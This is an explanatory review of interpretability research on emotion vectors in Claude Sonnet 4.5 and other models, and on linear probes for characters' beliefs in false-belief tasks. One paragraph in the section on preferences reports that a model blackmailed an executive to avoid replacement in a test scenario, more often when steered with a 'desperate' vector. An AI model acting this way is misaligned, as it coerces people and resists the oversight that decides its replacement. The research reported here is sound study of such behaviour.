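When a furious customer writes to a patient support agent, the conversation contains both anger and calm. A probe that detects anger in it doesn't show that the model represents who is angry. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for a distinction between the speaker's emotions and the other party's in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model made by their employer, Anthropic. Unlike Jaipersaud and colleagues, they also steered the model with the directions they found.

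### Making 171 emotion vectors

The researchers chose 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid", "smug" and "listless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue and thoughts. In one story about nervousness, a man keeps wiping his palms on his jeans.

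The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. An *emotion vector* is a difference of averages:

v = μₑ − μ̄

where μₑ is the average for the stories about one emotion and μ̄ is the average across all 171 emotions. Subtracting μ̄ removes whatever the stories have in common, such as Claude's style of fiction.

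Some of the remaining differences had nothing to do with emotion. To find them, the researchers ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and computed the *principal components* of the hidden states, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. They took enough components to cover half of the variation and removed them from every emotion vector:

v′ = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − (v · u₂)u₂ − … − (v · uₖ)uₖ

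Here u₁ to uₖ are the components, each of length 1. If an emotion vector were (3, 4) and the neutral dialogues varied mostly along the first coordinate, u₁ would be (1, 0) and the cleaned vector would be (0, 4). Cleaning removes these components because a direction along which emotionless text varies a lot is unlikely to be specific to emotion. It made the scores less noisy from token to token, but the main findings held without it.

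### The user's feeling and the fitting reply

In many conversations, the user's emotion matches the tone of a suitable reply, so a high score for "sad" could reflect either. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight messages for which the two should differ. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. In another, the user complains that the assistant's last response was useless.

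The emotion vectors' scores at two tokens had a correlation of only 0.11. The first token was the full stop near the end of the user's message, and the second was the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The score for "loving" was higher at the colon for all eight messages, including the complaint.

Next, the model wrote the first 20 tokens of a reply to each message, and the researchers averaged the emotion scores over those tokens. The scores at the colon correlated with the reply's scores at r = 0.87, compared with r = 0.59 for the scores at the full stop. This suggests that the hidden state at the colon contains information about the reply's tone before the model starts writing, and that this information isn't just a copy of the user's mood.

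Eight messages are a small sample, and the same vectors produced the scores on both sides of the correlation. An r of 0.87 therefore means that the scores are consistent from the colon to the reply, not that they match a human reader's judgement of the reply. Part of the correlation may also come from a fixed difference between the two speakers. If "loving" always scores high on the assistant's tokens and "desperate" always scores low, the colon will correlate with the reply even when the user's message has no effect. If all three correlations came from the same scores, 0.11 would be about the lowest value mathematically possible, so the researchers may have computed it on a different selection.

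### Whose emotion, on whose turn

The stories usually follow one character's feelings, so they can't show how a model represents two people's emotions separately. To study this, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with a randomly assigned emotion. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant, for example. Random assignment matters because angry people often receive apologies, so in ordinary conversations a direction that seems to represent one party's anger could easily represent the other's regret.

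For each emotion, they then computed four directions by varying whose emotion it was and whose turn the hidden states came from.

| | Human's turns | Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

If the model represented only that someone was angry, all four directions for anger should be alike. If it had one direction for the human's anger and another for the assistant's, the two directions in each row should match.

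The directions depended mainly on whether the angry party was speaking, rather than on whether that party was the human or the assistant. The direction for the human's anger on the human's turns was very similar to the one for the assistant's anger on the assistant's turns. The two directions for the anger of the party who wasn't speaking were also very similar to each other. But the present-speaker and other-speaker directions were nearly orthogonal, so moving along one barely changes the score on the other.

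The pattern remained when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names. The model therefore seems to use the same pair of directions for any two speakers and to switch their roles at each turn. This resembles the "mine or yours" representation in the Othello model.

The right angle is weak evidence by itself, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost orthogonal. The diagonal matches are stronger evidence, because random directions wouldn't produce them. The similarities among the other-speaker directions for different emotions also follow much the same pattern as those among the present-speaker directions, which suggests that both sets represent emotions.

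This is a result about interaction because the emotion is the same in all four cells of the table. There is no reason a detector of angry words would produce two unrelated directions for anger. The directions differ by the angry person's relation to the current speaker, which changes with the turn even if nobody's feelings change. On the assistant's turn, any information about the human's anger must come from earlier turns or from how the assistant responds.

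An assistant answering an angry person tends to write things like "I understand you're upset", so an other-speaker direction may partly represent a style of replying, which makes it harder to interpret. Steering the model's replies to the message "Hi, Claude" gave results consistent with this. The present-speaker direction for "afraid" produced a plea for help, while the other-speaker direction produced a reply telling the user "You're safe." The other-speaker direction for anger produced an apology.

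These examples show that the two directions can have different effects, but many of the steered replies were barely coherent. For example, when steered with the other-speaker direction for "surprised", the model generated a self-introduction as a chauffeur at a luxury car dealership.

The angles between directions also suggest that the present speaker is reacting to the other, at least for some emotions. The direction for the other speaker's anger is closest to those for the present speaker being sorry, guilty and docile, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. But the direction for the other speaker's happiness is closest to those for the present speaker being astonished, disgusted and horrified, which is hard to explain as a typical reaction. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that such patterns may come from the generated dialogues, since the model writing them may have followed its instructions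 better when the two emotions made a plausible pair.

This distinction matters when monitoring users' emotions. A present-speaker direction for anger measures the customer's anger on the customer's turns and the agent's anger on the agent's turns. Averaging its scores over the whole conversation can make a furious customer with a calm agent look the same as two mildly annoyed people.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

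The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If a character has just received terrible news but is discussing the weather, the scores may not show sadness, even though the character is still sad.

The researchers therefore tried to train a probe that would identify a character's emotion at every token, whether or not the emotion was affecting the conversation at that moment. They made five kinds of dialogue, each with a preamble that stated what the character felt. The probe was a logistic regression that chose among 15 emotions based on hidden states from the character's turns. They tested it on a held-out 10% of the data.

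| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71% |
| Hides it and displays a different one | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Tells a story whose characters feel something else | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

A probe that identifies hidden emotions three times out of four appears successful, since guessing would be right only 6.7% of the time. Many probing studies would have run no further tests.

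Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents and read the passages where it was most active. These passages contained little recognisable emotion, and even the highest scores were very low. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training data, and they did not treat the probe as evidence of a lasting emotional state.

Such quirks could come from the way they made the dialogues. For the neutral-topic condition, they used existing emotionless dialogues and generated only the preamble, so the character's lines shouldn't depend on the emotion. In the other four conditions, a model wrote the lines with the character's emotion in its instructions. The emotion may have influenced the wording even when the instructions said to hide it. This would explain why accuracy was so much lower on neutral topics. A text baseline trained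 only on the character's lines would show how much of the accuracy came from the wording.

The remaining 39% is still far above chance, and it presumably comes from information that attention heads carry over from the preamble. But the preamble names the emotion, so the probe may have picked up a trace of that word, much as a persona probe can pick up traces of a system prompt.

The test on ordinary documents isn't conclusive either. A direction for lasting sadness should be active on some sentences with no sadness in them, since that distinguishes it from the other vectors. Its strongest examples should still involve characters with some reason to be sad.

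The model may also not need to keep a lasting representation of Ana's sadness in every hidden state, because attention heads can retrieve that information from earlier tokens when the model has to write her next line. The researchers mention this possibility, and also that the model may represent the emotion non-linearly. The model could therefore keep track of everyone's feelings well even though the researchers did not find a direction.

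A related experiment shows that the label given to a direction can be misleading. The researchers generated dialogues in which a character feels one of the 15 emotions but displays another, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 possible pairs. They computed directions for the hidden emotions, thinking these might represent private feelings. But the direction for hidden anger was active when people said things like "I am not angry" in situations where they might well be. When the model was steered with the direction for hidden fear, a character facing a death threat replied, "I'm not afraid of anything." The researchers concluded that the directions represent *emotion deflection*, meaning that the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express.

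### Effects on preferences and behaviour

To test whether the model uses the emotion vectors, the researchers wrote 64 activities, ranging from explaining science in simple terms to defrauding elderly people. They asked the model to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

Some emotion vectors predicted the ratings well. An activity's rating had a correlation of 0.71 with its "blissful" score and −0.74 with its "hostile" score. The researchers then used each of 35 emotion vectors to steer the model on the tokens describing half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 212 points means winning about 77% of the time.

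Across the 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's score and the ratings predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85). This links decodability to causal use more closely than a few successful examples of steering would, because a correlation measured without intervening on the model predicted both the direction and the size of the effect.

It's less clear that steering changed the model's preferences rather than its understanding of the options. The researchers steered at a strength of 0.5, adding a vector half as long as a typical hidden state. In a separate test with "blissful" at the lower strength of 0.3, the model called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". If steering makes the model misread fraud as heartwarming, it may choose fraud even though its preferences haven't changed. The 35 results also aren't independent, because a vector's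 correlation with preference depended largely on how pleasant the emotion was (r = 0.76).

Much weaker steering also affected behaviour. In a scenario where an AI assistant could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time without steering. It did so 72% of the time with the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05, and never with the "calm" vector. Pleasantness alone can't explain these results, since steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail.

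All these experiments used the vectors from the stories, which are closer to the present-speaker directions than to the other-speaker ones. There is much less evidence that Claude uses a representation of the other party's emotions, and it consists mainly of the strange replies to "Hi, Claude."

### Emotion vectors in open models

The arrangement of the emotion vectors is the easiest finding to replicate. In Sonnet 4.5, the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, two much smaller open models.

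Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, closely followed the original procedure on Gemma-2-27B, a model that hadn't been trained as an assistant, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell recovered the core results, but also found much of the emotion vectors' arrangement in the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. More than half of the emotion vectors were most active on tokens with no conceptual content of their own.

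A model can therefore arrange emotions sensibly without representing who feels them. Sofroniew and colleagues expected a similar arrangement and treated it as a check on their vectors rather than a discovery. The claim that the model separates the present speaker's emotions from the other speaker's is stronger, and a matching arrangement does little to confirm it.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports a partial failure. Steering worked in small open models, and a separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 cases. But the cosine similarity between representations of opposite emotions was never negative. The lowest value for "happy" and "sad" was 0.32, while in Sonnet 4.5 opposites such as joy and sadness had negative values.

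Jeong takes this as a sign that Anthropic's method doesn't carry over to small models, but Jeong's method differed in an important way. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, while Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average across emotions. Suppose the average hidden states are (5, 4) for happy stories, (5, 0) for sad stories and (1, 2) for neutral text. Subtracting the neutral average gives (4, 2) and (4, −2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because both include a large component shared by emotional text. Subtracting the average of the two emotions gives (0, 2) and (0, −2), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

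Subtracting the average across emotions makes the vectors sum to zero, so each must have a negative cosine similarity with at least one other. The missing negative values may therefore be due more to the subtraction than to the models' small size. Jeong also used only 10 stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the original study.

Jeong found that emotion vectors were more distinct from one another when they came from stories the model was writing than when they came from passages it was reading, in all seven comparisons. But the writing condition had ten texts per emotion while the reading condition had three, and the hidden states came from different positions in the text, so the result may not mean that models represent emotions more clearly while writing.

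### From one dataset to another

Most of these vectors come from stories that a language model wrote on request, so they may not work on human writing. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) instead derives eight emotion directions from 7,417 Reddit comments and evaluates them with and without removing components found in neutral text.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, compared directions from synthetic sentences with directions from eight human-written datasets, including tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories and old German plays. The average cosine similarity between corresponding directions ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the model and whether the text was in English. But linear classifiers using the synthetic directions identified the emotion in human-written texts only 39% to 47% of the time, which is above chance but too inaccurate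 for monitoring people's feelings. Directions averaged over many texts can be similar even when the individual texts overlap too much to classify reliably.

In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) gave models from the Llama and Gemma families pairs of texts in which only one text expressed a given emotion. Directions from one dataset could be used to identify that text in other datasets almost as accurately as those datasets' own directions. This task is easier than naming the emotion in a single text.

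However, the prompt around the text made a large difference. When Llama-3.1-8B processed tweets without any instruction, a probe on the last token identified one of six emotions with at most 57% accuracy. The best accuracy rose to 81% with a short instruction to identify the emotion, but was only 58% with a longer instruction for the same purpose. If hidden states mainly contain what the model needs for its next words, a probe for emotion should do better when the model is about to name one. But the longer instruction barely helped, so asking for the emotion doesn't always improve the probe's accuracy much.

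### Scoring messages between AI agents

Researchers have begun to use emotion probes as measuring instruments. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, gave 50 AI agents different personas but no assigned task, and let them post and exchange messages on three simulated social platforms. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point and used linear probes to score the emotions and personality traits that the agents expressed.

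Most pairs of agents soon stopped talking, but a few kept in touch for at least seven hours in a row. What the agents expressed in their first two hours of contact modestly predicted which pairs would last, while similar personality test results did not. On average, 4.2% of pairs in contact formed a lasting connection. When both agents expressed similar emotions unusually strongly, the rate was 1.24 times as high, or about 5.2%.

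The probes also supported the view that emotions in these models are short-lived. An agent's persona predicted its average score on 199 of 241 personality traits, but on only 2 of 11 emotions. Scores on an agent's written reasoning predicted some of its later behaviour, such as how many messages it sent, even after the researchers corrected for its usual habits. This predictive power halved roughly every 60 to 90 minutes.

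These probes score each agent's own expression, and the researchers then calculated the similarity between two agents. The study therefore doesn't show that one agent's hidden states represent what the other feels, which an other-speaker direction would measure.

The link between emotion and lasting contact is also fragile. The emotional match at first contact added nothing to predictions of lasting contact once Alisch and colleagues controlled for how much the pair had talked in the same period. Agents that get along may write more, and message counts are much easier to measure than hidden states. In ten worlds run with a different model, Llama 4 Scout, pairs with strong and similar emotions were no more likely than other pairs to stay in touch.

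## Decoding what another person believes

Like an emotion, a belief belongs to a particular person, so a probe for beliefs has to distinguish one person's beliefs from another's. It also has to distinguish what a person believes from what is true. When the belief is true, a model can answer any question about it from the facts, without representing the person's view.

Psychologists avoid this problem with the *false-belief task*. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who understand that Sally didn't see the move say she will look in the basket. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people *theory of mind*.

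### One story, two sets of labels

One story in the BigToM dataset is about a barista named Noor, who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story and misses it in the other. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) followed each version with a statement about the pitcher and labelled it twice, once for whether it is true and once for whether Noor believes it. They call the first the "oracle" label, after an all-knowing observer, and the second the "protagonist" label.

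| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

A probe that tracks only the truth classifies Noor's belief correctly in the first two rows and incorrectly in the last two. If the data include both versions, its accuracy is 50%, which distinguishes it from a probe that tracks belief.

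The design also rules out a less obvious shortcut. Suppose the hidden states encode only two separate facts, whether the statement is true (t = 1 or 0) and whether Noor saw the swap (s = 1 or 0). A linear probe then computes the score at + bs + c, which gives a + b + c, b + c, a + c and c for the four rows. The first and last scores should be positive and the middle two negative, but both pairs add up to a + b + 2c, so no choice of a, b and c works. Such a probe can get at most three rows right, or 75%. It can do better only if the model has already combined the two facts in its hidden states.

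### Probes on attention heads

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression on the output of every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat, at the last token of the statement. In Mistral, many heads encoded whether the statement was true, and the best one predicted it with 97.8% accuracy. Most heads were no better than chance at predicting the protagonist's belief, but a small group in the middle layers did better, with a top accuracy of 78.3%. A probe that predicted both labels at once reached 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four combinations.

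The researchers compared their best heads with a baseline of 75% rather than 50%. The top ten belief heads beat it by only 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. It is more convincing that the best head did about equally well on true beliefs (81%) and false ones (76%), because a probe that got three of the four rows right would score 100% on one version of the story and 50% on the other. Mistral therefore probably combines what happened with what the character saw, though a linear probe recovers the result imperfectly.

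The 97.8% is less impressive than it looks. The swap happens in both versions of Noor's story, so the true statement always names the milk mentioned last. A probe could do well by detecting whether the statement matches the latest state of the pitcher, which is much simpler than tracking an all-knowing observer's point of view.

### Steering along the probe directions

To test whether the model uses the probe directions, Zhu and colleagues added them to the outputs of the most accurate heads while the model answered multiple-choice questions about characters' beliefs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Both" is the percentage of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

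| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "the protagonist believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "believed but false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

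The direction for the protagonist's belief had almost no effect, though it was the obvious candidate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger signal for the truth overpowers it. The direction that worked best came from the four-way probe and represents false statements that the protagonist believes.

In stories like Noor's, a believed but false statement always names the old state. Steering towards such statements may therefore just make the model give the outdated answer more often, which would raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones. Accuracy changed in this way in both models. In DeepSeek the two effects cancelled out, and the share of stories with two correct answers was slightly lower than with steering in a random direction. In Mistral that share rose a great deal, but the model had started with a strong bias towards the current state, and correcting a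 bias can raise the share even if the model gets no better at tracking who saw what.

Some of Mistral's errors before steering weren't about beliefs. In at least three of the answers that Zhu and colleagues list as corrected by steering, the unsteered model had named the right belief but chosen the wrong letter. Asked about a chef who hadn't noticed that a cat had crushed his tomatoes, it picked the option for "crushed" and then wrote that he believed they were "ripe and perfect".

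The direction carried over to other tasks. In Mistral, it raised accuracy from 30% to 40% on predicting what a character with a false belief would do, and from 22% to 38% on inferring a false belief from the character's actions. On the second task, however, accuracy for true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%. The direction also raised false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0% on ToMi, a dataset of stories with quite different wording, and left scores on a general knowledge test unchanged. So the direction isn't tied to one question format, and the model uses something that lies along it, though it's still unclear what.

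### Model size, tuning and wording

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, this time using the residual stream. Probes for the protagonist's belief were more accurate in larger models and in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning made the most difference in small models.

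Larger models are also better at answering questions about false beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, told models that Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. Three models with 7 billion parameters reliably answered that Carol thinks the cup is blue, but three with 3 billion did not. One of the smaller models scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter came last, so it was partly repeating the most recent colour. According to *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), larger models do better on false-belief questions only if they have also trained on a large amount of text.

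Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the prompt in four ways. They added ten random tokens, added a belief statement from an unrelated story, specified that the question was about the end of the story, or stated what the protagonist believed at the start. None of these changes affects the right answer, but accuracy could drop. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) summarise the results as showing that the all-knowing perspective was fairly stable, while representations of other people's beliefs were sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. Some of the drop may come from the probe itself. With two belief statements in the prompt, for instance, the last hidden state contains information about both, and a linear probe may mix them up.

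To check that the probes weren't relying on spurious patterns, Bortoletto and colleagues trained them on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. This check is limited because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the text, so a probe that relied entirely on a superficial cue would also fall to chance. They also reduced the hidden states to a small number of principal components, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. This second control is more useful for ruling out memorisation.

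### Beliefs in video

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied linear probing to models that process video and text together. In its dataset, GridToM, two characters move around a small grid with three rooms, and a closed door prevents a character from seeing what happens outside. Many attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, an open model, separated correct from incorrect combinations of viewpoint and belief.

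In the untuned results, GPT-4o answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones. It nearly always answered as if the character had missed the event, even when the door was open. Testing only false beliefs would not have revealed this error, so researchers also need true-belief stories as a comparison.

Steering raised the share of stories for which the model answered both questions correctly from 0.8% to 22.0% in LLaVA-Next-Video and from 23.6% to 31.2% in Qwen2-VL. A model that guessed independently on two-option questions would get both right 25% of the time, so the steered LLaVA-Next-Video still scored slightly below chance.

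*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses first-person videos of real life, without any text describing the events. Its intervention raised accuracy on belief questions from 38.9% to 45.3% in LLaVA-Next-Video and from 35.6% to 42.0% in Qwen2.5-VL, while people score about 72%. The probes distinguish right answers from wrong ones rather than decoding what a character believes. A head that detects whether an answer fits the video would therefore score well under these probes even if it didn't represent anyone's point of view.

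### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

All these studies compare one belief with another, or a belief with reality. None tests whether the same directions would respond to something that can be out of date but isn't a belief.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, made that comparison in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with some of the tests repeated in Gemma-2-27B-it. They used three kinds of prompt:

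- **Belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- **Photograph.** Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before it moves. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code.** A Python program copies a list with `b = a.copy()` and then changes an element of `a`. What is that element in `b`?

The right answer in each case is the old value. Each prompt has a counterpart in which Alice watches the move, the photographer arrives after it, or the program runs `b = a`, which makes `b` another name for the same list. The right answer to these counterparts is the new value. Psychologists have used false photographs as a comparison with false beliefs since 1990, because a photograph can be outdated but has no mind.

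#### Swapping one head at a time

The researchers wanted to separate heads that carry the answer from heads that carry *divergence*, meaning that a belief, photograph or copy no longer matches the world. They used pairs of prompts that have the same answer but differ in divergence. In the first prompt, the truck moves from Elm to Juniper without Alice knowing, so she would go to Elm. In the second, it moves from Juniper to Elm while she watches, so she would also go to Elm.

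They then ran the second prompt with one head's output, at the final token, replaced by its output from the first. A head that carries only the answer "Elm" changes nothing. A head that carries "her belief is out of date" should push the model towards the truck's old location in the second story, which is Juniper. The score for the head is

s = [ℓ(Juniper) − ℓ(Elm)] with the swap − [ℓ(Juniper) − ℓ(Elm)] without it

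where ℓ is the logit, the raw score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. Repeating this for all 1,920 heads in Qwen, and averaging over many pairs and several stories, gives a list of 1,920 numbers that the researchers call a fingerprint.

They made a second fingerprint from pairs in which only the answer changed, and a third from pairs in which both changed. The heads that mattered for divergence were mostly in layers 29–35, and those that mattered for the answer in layers 36–46. The two fingerprints had a correlation of only 0.21. But their sum predicted the third fingerprint almost perfectly:

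x(both) ≈ x(divergence) + x(answer), with r = 0.98

Neither fingerprint did as well alone (0.81 for divergence and 0.72 for the answer). In Gemma, the sum's correlation was 0.986. The addition is approximate, since the best fit in Qwen weights the answer fingerprint at 0.79 instead of 1. Still, the result suggests that the model handles these stories in two separable steps, first detecting that a belief is out of date and then retrieving a location. It also suggests that no large group of heads matters only when divergence and the answer change together.

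#### The same heads for all three tasks

The divergence fingerprints were similar across the tasks, with correlations of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.87 between beliefs and code, and 0.85 between photographs and code.

Sahin and colleagues then selected 22 heads for their effect on belief stories and steered them with difference-of-means directions computed from each task. On belief prompts, the direction from belief stories shifted the logit difference between the two answers by 20.9, the one from code by 15.6, and the one from photographs by 23.2. The photograph direction thus had a larger effect than the belief direction, even though the researchers had computed the belief direction from the same prompts they tested it on. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect.

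Transfer was weaker from beliefs to photographs and code than the reverse. The belief direction had 68% of the effect of the photograph direction on photograph prompts, and 36% of the effect of the code direction on code prompts. This suggests that the tasks share a mechanism, but each may also involve something the others don't.

The researchers point out that the outdated location always comes first in the stories, so the heads could be signaling "use the earlier one". In code, the researchers could vary position separately. When they kept the answer's position fixed, swapping the heads' outputs still had about 90% or more of its usual effect. This makes position an unlikely explanation for code and, by extension, for the stories.

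It's less clear how much the divergence signal controls the final answer. The researchers added a single direction for false belief to the residual stream just before the retrieval heads. In stories where the character's belief was true, those heads shifted their attention from the truck's current location to its old one, but the model chose the old location only 31% of the time. Subtracting the direction from false-belief stories switched just 5% of the answers.

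### A concept narrower than the mechanism

A linear probe trained on these layers to detect whether a character has a false belief would probably be accurate, given how strongly the heads respond. Steering along the probe's direction would change the model's answers about beliefs, so the direction would also pass a test for causal use. But it would also respond to an old photograph or a copied list. The label "false belief" would therefore misdescribe what the model computes, even though it fit every training example.

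Testing whether a probe detects beliefs or only outdated information requires examples that are out of date but involve no beliefs, such as a photograph of a scene that has since changed. More belief stories can't settle the question, however varied they are, because they all involve outdated information too. Zhu and colleagues' transfer tests all involved characters with beliefs. Their most effective direction, the one for statements that are believed but false, is where one would expect an "out of date" signal to appear, but they didn't test it on photographs.

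The difference matters if, for example, a company wants to know when its assistant represents a user as mistaken, so that it can check whether the assistant corrects the user or takes advantage of the mistake. During a programming session, a probe trained on stories like Alice's could raise an alarm every time the code reads from an old copy of a file, even if the user isn't mistaken.

Steele and colleagues told models with about 7 billion parameters that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is actually red. They found a small set of directions that holds the colour, and replacing its contents changed answers about the real colour almost as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. A second set of directions, active where the question is asked, separates belief from reality by selecting which colour to report. A probe could therefore read "what Anna believes" from directions that the model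 uses for any colour. Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), covers their finding that the same arrangement also serves fictional, counterfactual and past situations.

"Divergence" may also be the wrong label. In one of Sahin and colleagues' tests, the program changed one element of a list and then requested a different element from the copy, which still matched the original. The heads' outputs depended more on whether the list was a separate copy than on whether the requested value had changed. They therefore seem to signal that the model should use the other record, more than that a value is out of date. The outputs also varied with the element's position in the text, so this test is inconclusive.

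### Would people look any different?

One could object that this standard is unfair, because people may also track beliefs with general-purpose mechanisms, and nobody concludes that they don't understand beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues note that psychologists still disagree about whether people track beliefs by applying a theory of how minds work, by imagining themselves in the other person's place, or by some combination of the two.

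Evidence from neuroscience suggests at least some specialisation. The right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs, although Sahin and colleagues cite work that questions this interpretation. Activity there also encodes what a person believes, whether or not the belief is true. The divergence heads in Qwen do nearly the opposite, since they encode that a belief is outdated but not what it is about.

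The objection is a good reply to the claim that a model with general mechanisms can't be reasoning about beliefs. Sahin and colleagues don't make that claim, and they leave open whether the model also has belief-specific circuits that their tests missed. But the objection doesn't justify the probe's label, because a direction that responds to photographs would be a poor detector of beliefs even if human brains worked in the same way.

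Better comparison stimuli could separate the two readings. Sahin and colleagues suggest stories with three or more locations, or with two characters who hold different outdated beliefs. With only two locations, a signal for a particular memory is hard to tell apart from a general preference for the older answer. If Alice last saw the truck on Elm Avenue and Bob last saw it on Oak Street, both beliefs are out of date, so knowing that a belief is outdated isn't enough to predict where either of them will go. They also propose cases where someone sees an object move and then hears, wrongly, that it is back in its old place, so the person holds a false belief despite having seen the change.

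The most direct test would put a belief and a photograph in the same story. Alice has a photograph of the truck on Elm Avenue, but she has since watched the truck move to Juniper Lane, so the photograph is outdated and her belief is correct. A second version could make her belief outdated and the photograph current. If the model has a representation specific to beliefs, some direction should track Alice's belief but not the content of the photograph, and ablating it should impair answers about where she will go to find the truck without affecting answers about what the photograph shows. If every direction that works for one also works for the other, it becomes much more likely that the model uses a general representation for both.

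Even this would only test a model that reads about other people and answers an explicit question. Van Duijn and colleagues would like researchers to intervene on represented beliefs while a model plays a game such as Hanabi, in which players must infer what their partners know without being asked to. They know of no one who has done this.

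## Which layers carry the signal

For every probe described so far, researchers had to choose which layers or attention heads to read from. The persuasion probes read from near the end of the model, and the emotion vectors in Claude from about two-thirds of the way through. Researchers usually choose with a *layer sweep*, training the same kind of probe at every layer and plotting its accuracy against depth. The peak of this curve shows where a linear classifier most easily recovers a label such as "angry" or "persuaded", but does not establish where the model computes it. The peak's location also depends on the choice of tokens and test data.

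### How a layer sweep works

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for emotion at every layer. They used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" for anger. For each description, they averaged the model's hidden states over the tokens at each of 29 levels (the token embeddings and the outputs of the 28 layers). They then trained a separate logistic regression on the averages from each level.

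The layer was chosen by cross-validation, with 800 descriptions held out. Layer 11 did best, with 65.6% accuracy. The layer-11 probe was then run once on the held-out descriptions and scored 63.6%. Guessing would score 10%, and a classifier using weighted word counts scored 54.6%.

The curve rose through the early layers, stayed roughly level from layer 8 to layer 17, and fell towards the end. So "layer 11" stands for a plateau covering about a third of the model. With 800 test examples, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, too large to distinguish neighbouring layers on the plateau.

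Choosing the layer before using the test data matters because picking the layer with the best test score overstates its accuracy. Suppose all 28 layers had a true accuracy of 64%, and a researcher tested each on the same 100 examples. Each score would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 28 scores would be about 74% on average. Neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but it grows as the test set shrinks.

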